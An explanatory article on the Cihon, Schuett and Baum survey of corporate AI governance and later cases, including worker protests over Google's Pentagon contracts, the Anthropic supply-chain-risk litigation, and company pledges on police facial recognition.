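# Corporate Governance of AI in the Public Interest: The Argument of Cihon, Schuett and Baum

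## What the paper argues: nine kinds of actor and their means of influence

The corporate governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers how people manage, operate, regulate and finance the companies that build or use AI. Executives and boards of directors make most of the major decisions, but employees, shareholders, customers, campaigners, journalists and governments can all put pressure on them. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum surveyed the subject in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, published in the journal *Information* in July 2021. They asked how nine kinds of actor, three inside the company and six outside it, can improve how companies govern their AI to better serve the public interest. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first survey of the field.

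Three cases recur throughout the survey. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone video. In 2019, OpenAI cautiously released its language model GPT-2. In 2020, several companies decided to stop supplying police with facial recognition.

Cihon signed the paper as an independent consultant in San Francisco, Schuett for the Legal Priorities Project in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Baum for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in Washington. The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation paid for the research. The authors declared no conflict of interest but disclosed that Cihon had gone to work for GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, after they researched and drafted the paper. Microsoft is one of the four companies the paper concentrates on, along with Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Facebook. A month after publication, a summary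 that Schuett (2021) wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute listed him as a policy research intern at DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. Both jobs are relevant to readers, but neither proves bias, and the paper openly discusses failures at Google.

### Definitions

Cihon, Schuett and Baum use "corporate governance" broadly to include a company's legal status, the relationship between its investors and executives, the flow of information inside and outside the company, and specific operational decisions at any level.

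Cihon, Schuett and Baum do not choose among different ways of judging the public interest, such as by costs and benefits, by what voters prefer, or by fundamental rights and duties. They reject only the position that a company's sole aim should be to maximize profit for its shareholders, and they acknowledge that some scholars of corporate governance still hold it.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum define an actor as a person or body able to affect how a company governs its AI. The term is narrower than "stakeholder", which usually also includes anyone affected by a company's conduct. Future generations, for example, are not actors because they cannot influence a company today, but their interests still count as part of the public interest.

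For AI itself the authors settle on a social definition: AI is whatever people generally consider to be AI, which in practice mostly means machine learning. They divide the life of an AI system into four phases, following an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

1. Research and design. Developers identify a task, choose a type of model and measures of performance, and collect, clean and check the data.
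2. Testing. They measure how well the system performs and compare its behavior with that of earlier versions.
3. Putting into production. They run launch tests, check compliance with regulations and decide who will be responsible for the system.
4. Operation and monitoring. They watch the system's outputs and effects, and if they find a problem they return to an earlier phase or withdraw the system.

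The authors use this lifecycle as a minimum test. An effort to improve governance must affect at least one phase, because otherwise no actual AI system changes. If a company publishes ethical principles but goes on choosing the same data, running the same tests and launching the same products, the principles have not yet achieved anything by this test. Passing the test is not enough, since a change to a real system can be for the worse. The phases also help to explain what each actor can do. Researchers who can work freely have the most direct influence at the start, when they choose data and methods. Journalists and the public mostly see finished products, so their pressure tends to come late.

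### The argument

Cihon, Schuett and Baum argue that corporate governance of AI matters to everyone because companies play a major part, perhaps the main part, in AI research, development and deployment. They argue that many kinds of people can influence this governance, including people who hold no position in the company, and can do so without waiting for anyone to create a special institution. They add that progress often requires several kinds of actor at once.

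The survey gives less weight to special institutions than much of the earlier work did. Cath and colleagues had called for new multistakeholder institutions to govern AI, meaning standing bodies that bring together companies, governments, academics and nonprofits. Calo had proposed a US federal body for robotics, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith had proposed an international regulator. Cihon, Schuett and Baum consider multistakeholder institutions important but treat them as one means among many. They think the pacing problem, the tendency of governments to respond late to new technology, gives everyone else a role in the meantime.

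The argument sets aside multistakeholder institutions, but these overlap with its nine kinds of actor. The best-known one in the field is the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, nonprofits and media outlets. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also count it as an industry consortium, which is one of the nine, and it has a part in their account of GPT-2. One of their three main cases therefore depends to some degree on a multistakeholder institution.

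Cihon, Schuett and Baum rely mainly on the three running cases to support the claim that actors do best together. They describe how one actor can make it easier for others to act. The media, for example, can carry workers' concerns to a wider audience, help the public apply pressure and prompt governments to act. But their own material includes a counterexample. In 2018 about 6,000 Amazon employees demanded in a letter that the company stop applying AI to oil extraction, and shareholders made the same demand in a resolution. Management carried on even though workers and investors were acting together. Cihon, Schuett and Baum say only that progress "often" depends on collaboration, which is compatible with this failure. A handful of chosen cases cannot show how often collaboration works, or how often one actor would have been enough.

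### The nine actors

The table lists the actors in the paper's order, with the main means of influence and the main limits that the authors admit for each. A shareholder resolution is a proposal that a company's shareholders vote on, usually without binding its management. An industry consortium is a body through which several companies act together on AI, sometimes with other members. Soft law consists of standards and commitments that are not binding in themselves but that people expect to gain some legal effect, for instance because a court may treat compliance with an industry standard as good enough.

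| Actor | Means of influence | Limits the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Policies, review processes, oversight bodies, company culture | Principles may create only the appearance of good conduct; oversight bodies have had mixed success |
| Workers | Design choices; raising concerns, open letters, leaks, walkouts, unions | Risk of reprisal; influence depends on receptive managers and scarce skills |
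| Investors | Talks with management, resolutions, replacing the board, selling shares, lawsuits | Resolutions seldom pass or bind; founders may hold most of the votes |
| Partners and competitors | Contract terms, insurance conditions, reputation, rivalry, example | The largest AI companies often dictate terms; insurers struggle to price new or extreme risks |
| Industry consortia | Best practices and standards, which may become soft law | They can also lobby against the public interest |
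| Nonprofits | Research, advocacy, coalitions, education | Scarce money, some of it from AI companies |
| The public | Choice of products, votes, protest | Complex issues; high costs of switching products; little view of early phases |
| The media | Investigation, explanation, publicity | Shrinking budgets; thin coverage of early phases and of risks without precedent |
| Governments | Binding rules, taxes and liability, procurement, soft law, public information | Weak enforcement; no agreed legal definition of AI |

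Managers have the most direct means of influence, but the survey shows how easily these can fail. Google set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders to advise it on AI, and met an outcry over who sat on it. The company shut the council down one week after announcing it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recount in *How to design an AI ethics board*, so the council is very unlikely to have affected any phase of an AI system's life cycle.

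The authors' example of influence through partners comes from outside the AI industry. In 2020, investors in the delivery company FedEx, a major partner of the Washington Redskins football team, pushed FedEx to call on the team to change its name, which had racist connotations, and the team agreed. The authors suggest that people in the partners and competitors of AI companies may find similar opportunities to influence those companies. The analogy is limited because anyone can see whether a team has changed its name, while a customer who asks an AI developer to choose its training data more carefully may have no way to check the result.

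Nonprofits often contribute through research. Upturn, a nonprofit that works on equity in technology, joined researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California to study housing advertisements on Facebook. The study produced evidence that Facebook's delivery of these advertisements discriminated illegally, as people had already suspected. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite it as an example of research aimed at influencing a company, but report no resulting change at Facebook.

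Cihon, Schuett and Baum's example of weak enforcement also concerns Facebook. In 2011 the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator that had accused it of violating its own privacy policy. The violations continued, most notably in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. In 2019 Facebook settled again, agreeing to pay an unprecedented 5 billion dollars and accept strict monitoring. The penalty was about 27% of its profit that year, which was nearly 18.5 billion dollars, and they remark that one could see it as simply a cost of business. Annual profit is a rough measure of deterrence, however. A fine deters if it exceeds what the company expected to gain from the violation, allowing for the chance of escaping punishment, and they do not estimate that gain.

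### Forecasts and limits

Cihon, Schuett and Baum expect the balance of influence among the nine kinds of actor to shift. In 2021 people with AI skills were hard to hire and hard to replace, which gave them influence over their managers. The authors predict that this influence will fall if the supply of skilled workers grows faster than demand. Demand could also shrink if the technology plateaued or society rejected some of its uses.

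A second forecast concerns major breakthroughs, such as systems that can do most human work or that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Companies that owned such systems could gain much more economic and political power, and action from within those companies, especially by managers and investors, would then matter more. Cihon, Schuett and Baum add that the same breakthroughs could alarm the public and policymakers and so lead to more government action. Both could happen at once, and the authors do not say which effect would be stronger, so almost any course of events would fit the forecast. The prediction about workers is easier to test, because one can check it against the labor market.

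Cihon, Schuett and Baum acknowledge that their survey is mostly qualitative and not exhaustive. Their cases are, at least in part, a convenience sample, chosen because they were readily available rather than by a systematic method. They concentrate on large companies and on the United States and Europe, and they do not analyze whether the actions they list are feasible or desirable in a given political culture. GCRI (2021) notes in its own summary that they did not assess effectiveness either, and adds that some opportunities are plainly more important than others and that management can often be especially influential. The paper therefore offers little guidance to a campaigner who can fund only one project and must choose among the nine kinds of actor. The authors name evaluating these options as a task for later research.

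### The correction of October 2021

The survey also wrongly stated, as evidence that companies lead in AI, that corporate researchers in the United States had published over 50% more AI papers in 2018 than academics had. GCRI had repeated the claim in its summary, which it corrected on October 28, 2021, to say that academic researchers publish substantially more.

The authors had cited the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, a statistical report from Stanford University. Its charts of papers by type of institution show a relatively large corporate share in the United States, but they exclude academia, which accounts for 85% of US papers according to the accompanying text. The error probably came from misreading those charts. Even if companies had written every remaining paper, academic papers would have outnumbered corporate ones by more than five to one.

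Counts of published papers measure research, but the survey deals mainly with systems that companies build, sell and operate, and there the lead of companies is hard to dispute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the current edition, industry produced 87 notable AI models in 2025 and academia produced one, even though academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry wrote 11.5%. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of models by hand and includes only those it considers noteworthy. The count also describes 2025 rather than 2018, although Stanford HAI reports that industry's share grew steadily over the preceding decade.

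The premise therefore survives, with better evidence than Cihon, Schuett and Baum gave for it. The error does more harm to what they say about early research. They suggest that people concerned with advanced future AI look closely at basic research, because such systems may first appear there, inside companies. If academics write most of the papers, much of this first phase takes place outside companies, beyond the reach of most of the means in the table. They partly answer this elsewhere in the survey, where they say that corporate researchers often care about academic norms and conference rules, so universities and conferences can influence companies too. The corrected figures make that route look more important than it did in the original text.

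### Advice without a standard

A more basic objection is that advice on serving the "public interest" may seem empty until someone defines the term. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, set out this difficulty, though not as a criticism of this survey. The term has no universal definition, and they quote a description of it as an "empty vessel" for whatever values the user prefers. Governments and AI companies both profess commitment to the public interest, but their shared language hides disagreement about what it requires. People on opposite sides of a dispute over what a chatbot may say, or what part AI may play in political persuasion, can each claim to speak for it. In Züger's *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (2024), the two professors warn that companies could use "public interest AI" as a marketing label, because business aims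 diverge from the public's.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum reply that they set out to clarify mechanisms. An open letter puts pressure on managers whatever its signatories believe, and it is possible to describe accurately how that pressure works without a theory of the public good. They concede that different conceptions of the public interest lead to different standards and practical advice, and that later studies should adopt more specific conceptions.

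That is a fair defense of the survey as a description of who can influence companies and how, but it does less to justify the authors' frequent use of the word "improve". A pacifist and a general would disagree about whether Google's departure from Project Maven improved anything, and nothing in the survey could settle the matter. The same means can also serve opposite ends. Shareholders can use a resolution to demand more caution or less, and the authors observe that consortia can lobby against the public. The authors reject profit as the sole aim, which rules out one answer but leaves most of the real disputes unresolved.

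Cohen and Suzor argue that if people cannot agree on what the public interest is, the pressing questions become who decides and how others can challenge the decision. They distrust consultations that a company runs itself, because the company chooses the agenda and may ignore the result. They ask instead for public contestability, meaning that outsiders can challenge a company's decisions and the company has to respond. They say this requires that people be able to organize, that power within the system be divided, and that the public have independent sources of information.

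The nine actors already supply some of this. Unions and nonprofits organize people, and journalists and researchers provide independent information. But influence in the survey depends on leverage, such as scarce skills, voting shares or a company's fear of bad publicity. People who are affected by an AI system but have no leverage do not count as actors under the paper's definition, and they must hope that someone else takes up their cause. The objection therefore identifies a limit of the survey, which can help people who already know what they want from a company but cannot help them judge whether they are right to want it.

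### Reception and later work

Some later works cite the survey for its premise rather than its list of actors. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of methods for auditing AI systems, cites it on the major role private companies play in designing and deploying AI. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) cites it on the influence US technology companies have over both the technology and how it is regulated. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted Schuett's summary in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

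Cihon, Schuett and Baum continued to work on related questions, and wrote a paper on AI certification with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp. Baum and Schuett then published *The case for long-term corporate governance of AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do good. By "long-term" they meant the governance of AI that could affect the long-term future. According to GCRI's summary, they argued that the subject is important, that communities concerned with long-term AI issues had relatively neglected it, and that those communities could take practical steps to improve this governance. Cihon led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub and later entered government. His TechCongress profile describes him as a senior advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, where he leads industry partnerships and standards development.

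Schuett's later work with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier examines ethics boards, which appear in the managers' row of the table. They define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior, and they identify five choices a company must make when creating one: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether these bind the company, and what resources it gets. Such a board might, for example, review the release of new models or give whistleblowers someone to turn to. It usually cannot force the company's directors to act, and much therefore depends on whether they take risk seriously.

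The 2021 survey presented the ethics board of Axon, a police equipment supplier, as a success because management had followed its advice on one product. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for drones with tasers for use in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Schuett and colleagues have since listed the board among the failures.

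## Google's military contracts: pressure from workers and journalists

### Project Maven

The 2018 campaign against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project, is the clearest example in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* of workers and journalists together changing a company's decision. An anonymous source leaked Google's role in the project to the technology news site Gizmodo. Cihon, Schuett and Baum think the source probably worked at Google, although Gizmodo did not say so. Over 3,000 employees then signed an open letter opposing the work. The Next Web, in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, gives final figures of about 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations.

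Google's management announced that it would leave the project and let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published AI principles in which it pledged not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum find a pattern in the Google case that recurs elsewhere. A worker who knows about a controversial project tells a journalist. Once the story is out, other workers can speak about the project without being the ones who revealed it. They then use an open letter to turn their general concern into a specific demand on management. The first worker takes most of the risk, so the pattern depends on someone willing to leak and a journalist who protects the source.

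The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the software company Palantir took over the work. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the military has since used the system to select targets in the conflict with Iran, with support from Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The outcome met the demands of employees who wanted Google to stay out of such work, but not of anyone who wanted the military not to use AI in this way. Google also gave up little money by withdrawing, since the contract was worth only a few million dollars.

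### Other campaigns and the conditions for success

Two more campaigns at Google in 2018 followed a similar course. The Intercept, a news site, reported, apparently from a source inside the company, that Google was working on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Over 1,000 employees signed a letter against it, and management later ended the project. Then the New York Times found that Google had made large payments to senior executives who left after credible accusations of sexual harassment. Thousands of workers walked out to demand new policies on harassment and diversity, and the organizers later wrote that management had made some but not all of the changes.

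Worker pressure failed at Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft employees published an open letter asking the company to drop its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). Microsoft kept its bid, and its president, Brad Smith, replied by setting out the company's policy on military contracts. Amazon's management also carried on after employees wrote letters about oil extraction and the sale of facial recognition to police.

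In the survey's account, the successes all followed a leak or a press investigation, while the authors mention none before the failures. But the successes were also all at Google, where managers were unusually willing to listen at the time, so these cases don't show how much of the effect was due to journalism and how much to management. The number of signatures explains little, since Google ended Dragonfly after about 1,000 signatures, while Amazon did not change its position on oil after about 6,000.

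According to Cihon, Schuett and Baum, workers influence managers most when their skills are hard to replace, when managers are receptive, and when staff can organize and speak without fear of retaliation. In 2021, they already saw the last condition weakening at Google. The company had fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a disagreement over a paper critical of its research on large language models. Several other employees claimed that Google had fired them for labor organizing. Management had also hired a team to moderate internal discussion forums and stopped holding regular meetings where employees could address executives.

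### Google returns to military work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents based on its Gemini models, though only for unclassified work.

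News then leaked that Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. In April 2026, more than 580 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The Next Web reports that the signers included senior DeepMind researchers and over 20 directors and vice presidents. They argued mainly that classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google could not see or limit what the military did with its models. Google signed the contract the same day, according to The Decoder.

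The signatories' argument also implies a weakness in the pattern of leaks and letters, because workers can leak only what they know. When a model runs on a classified network, the developer cannot see the last phase of its life cycle, operation and monitoring. Google employees can leak the terms of a contract for classified work, but they will rarely know what the military does under it.

The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". Under one clause, the system is not intended for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight", and the Pentagon should avoid these uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that this wording makes such uses unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily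 require a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Another clause gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November and said the company still shared the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. If the lawyers are right, Google cannot enforce that view. Management also told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

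The protest continued after the signing. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Alex Turner recounts how he tried to stop the deal from inside. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give way, and the company never evaluated the framework he had drafted for limits and oversight on government contracts. He anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his framework even if Google had adopted it.

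Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, had also signed the letter. She stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In interviews for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel and discussed the role a union could play in dissent. A union could give DeepMind's staff a lasting way to organize, but neither the letter nor the resignations had undone the contract.

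### Why the result was different

Some protesters blame the labor market for workers' reduced influence. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened workers' influence across the industry. She said companies want to redirect money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said automation was reducing headcounts and making internal pressure harder to build.

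This partly bears out the 2021 forecast by Cihon, Schuett and Baum, who expected workers to lose influence through a surplus of skilled people or a slump in demand for AI. Workers at Google do seem to have lost influence, but Laura Nolan and the researcher attribute this to continued improvements in AI, which have led companies to expect to need fewer engineers. Their evidence is testimony from the losing side rather than data on hiring and pay. Being easier to replace also cannot fully explain the workers' loss of influence, because senior AI researchers and vice presidents should be among the hardest people to replace, and their signatures did not change the decision.

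Tighter control of internal communication explains the size of the protest better than its failure. Laura Nolan said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract and some had not heard of the letter. The Next Web reports that a third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. This fits the survey's point about room to organize, and it may explain why the letter at first drew hundreds of names instead of thousands. But the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, roughly as many people as opposed Dragonfly.

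Beatrice Nolan reported that by May, OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms. That makes it easier for Google's managers to argue that refusing would achieve nothing. But there were willing rivals in 2018 too, when Microsoft kept its bid for JEDI and Palantir stood ready to take over Maven. The money at stake changed more, from a contract worth a few million dollars to a classified AI market that The Next Web puts in the tens of billions.

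Finally, by the time Google signed, the government had shown that it would punish refusal. In February 2026 Anthropic declined similar terms, and the Pentagon barred it from certain government work by designating it a supply-chain risk, a supplier found to endanger national security. The threat of similar punishment may explain why Google accepted such permissive terms, but not why it returned to military work. Google had won the cloud contract and dropped its pledges well before the Anthropic dispute. Most likely, management had already chosen this business, and a weaker workforce and a threatening customer made the choice easier to defend. These changes came together in a single case, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

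### The government as customer

Cihon, Schuett and Baum hoped that governments would use their purchases to raise standards. If agencies buy only AI systems that meet high standards of safety and ethics, companies have a reason to adopt those standards. The authors recognized that a purchase can itself be controversial, as with facial recognition for police, but they did not discuss a government that refuses to buy a system unless the company removes safeguards.

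On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In negotiations, the company agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

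On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

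Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on his use of one, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. She first blocked the government's actions on March 26, writing that they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, as Tillman reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*.

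On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it due process, and had no basis for treating it as a saboteur. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

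Anthropic lost the second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in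 favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the wider bans, but for now the appeal ruling keeps it out of military contracts.

The Pentagon has a serious case for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker case for ordering contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic itself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. An elected government also has a better claim than a software vendor to speak for the public.

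Other companies have reason to worry about the appeal ruling. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a supplier a "risk", which leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that US companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Procurement has turned out to be as powerful as the survey supposed, but buyers can use it to lower standards as easily as to raise them.

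The dispute gave workers one way to exert pressure that the survey only hinted at. Those who could not stop their own employer from accepting the Pentagon's terms could still help a competitor resist them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also signed a brief for Anthropic.

### The ChatGPT boycott

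OpenAI's experience suggests that outside pressure can still work. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government moved against Anthropic. Some of its employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

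The boycott did not make OpenAI leave the Pentagon, and its effect on the contract is hard to judge from outside. Bullock told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of the text, and he warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Even so, OpenAI conceded more than Google did. Part of the difference may be that customers joined the protest against OpenAI, while the organized opposition at Google came mainly from staff. Timing probably mattered too. Google signed about two months later, on terms that lawyers considered looser, and drew less public scrutiny.

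## Police facial recognition: campaigners, competitors, shareholders and lawmakers

The dispute over police facial recognition involved more kinds of actors than the protests over Google's military work. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* describes how researchers measured bias in face analysis software, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against its sale to police, and workers and shareholders pressured Amazon. Amazon kept selling the software for two years. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on the technology within days of one another.

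Amazon's service, Rekognition, compares faces in different images and estimates how likely they are to show the same person. Police can use it to check a photograph of an unknown suspect against a collection of arrest photographs. Amazon sells it through its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### Research and early pressure

The best-known study in this case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested services that label a face as male or female from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, but not Amazon. (Gebru, then at Microsoft, is the researcher whom Google later fired.) Two existing collections of test images consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a service could do badly on darker faces and still get a good average score. The researchers therefore assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa,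 Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker groups.

The services mislabeled between 20.8% (Microsoft) and 34.7% (IBM) of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for at least 61% of the errors. The European photographs tended to be better than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were consistent in quality and showed a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern.

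A service that mistakes a woman for a man will not necessarily match her to the wrong arrest photograph, because guessing gender and identifying a person are different tasks. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits work by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji in 2018 and 2019 with revealing racial and gender bias in Rekognition. The ACLU tested Rekognition's matching, which is closer to what the police do, and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people who had been arrested. Amazon disputed that test, according to Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*.

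The ACLU revealed in 2018 that Amazon was selling facial recognition technology to police, and it led a coalition of civil rights, religious, community and labor groups that called on the company to stop. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter with the same demand. Khalili recalls in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* that Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, told employees he felt positive about the value the service gave all its customers, including police. The ACLU later reported that its campaign had failed.

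Shareholders then put forward two proposals for Amazon's 2019 annual meeting. Amazon tried to keep them off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, required a vote, CNN (2019) reported. One proposal would have stopped sales of Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The other asked for an independent study of the risks. Cihon, Schuett and Baum mention only the proposed sales ban for 2019 and date the request for a study to 2020, which understates investors' early interest.

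The 2019 votes in the table come from GeekWire's reporting. The later votes come from *AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in the resolution database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network.

| Year | Proposal | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stop sales to governments, with an exception | 2.42% |
| 2019 | Independent study | 27.55% |
| 2020 | Independent study | 31.9% |
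| 2021 | Independent study | 34.33% |
| 2022 | Independent study | 40.69% |
| 2023 | Independent study | 37.48% |

The 2019 percentages count abstentions as votes against, but excluding abstentions would raise support for the study only to about 28%. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, controlled about 16% of the shares. Among the other shareholders, 37% backed the study, according to *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*, published by Open MIC, which organized the proposal.

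Investors were much more willing to ask for information than to give up sales. Cihon, Schuett and Baum point out that a resolution can improve a company's conduct even when it fails, and Amazon may have taken notice of a vote of this size. But support for the study was highest two years after Amazon paused police use, and shareholders were still asking for the same study in 2023.

### June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. On June 8 IBM told Congress it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition software. On June 10 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then said his company had no plans to sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to press coverage collected by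 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The protests are the best explanation for the timing. The research, the ACLU's campaign and the staff letter all dated from 2018 and had not changed Amazon's policy, whereas the protests affected all three companies at once. But researchers and campaigners had already shown how police violence and facial recognition were connected. Without that work, anger at the violence might not have led to a demand about software, and the companies might have responded with donations and statements instead. Cihon, Schuett and Baum suggest only that the ACLU and the research "may have laid the groundwork".

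The case for competitors' influence is weaker. Smith acknowledged what IBM and Amazon had done, but he might have done the same without their example. Cihon, Schuett and Baum concede that each company might have changed course on its own. They also suggest that the companies may have been competing for customers as public opinion shifted, or may have wanted to follow a good example, but the order of the announcements does not show which motive mattered.

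Amazon did not explain the timing of its decision, according to Pisani's Associated Press report, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (2020). Its statement did say that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and that a year might be enough time to do so. Democrats had just proposed limits on federal police use as part of a larger police reform bill. A company loses little by pausing if it expects new rules soon, and its restraint may help it influence them.

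The pause probably cost Amazon little money as well. Nobody outside the company knew how many police forces used Rekognition. In 2019 its customer page listed only one local agency, the sheriff's office of Washington County, while police in Orlando were running a second trial, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Microsoft had already refused to let a California agency put Microsoft's software on body and vehicle cameras. As with Project Maven, outsiders and workers got their way on business that the companies could easily afford to lose.

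### What became of the pledges

Amazon still has its moratorium, but the wording is narrower than most people understood in 2020. The original announcement referred only to "police use". Computer Weekly compared archived copies of Amazon's service terms in *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. A copy from June 24, 2020, did not mention the moratorium, and from June 26 the terms limited it to criminal investigations. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" without giving reasons, Courthouse News reported.

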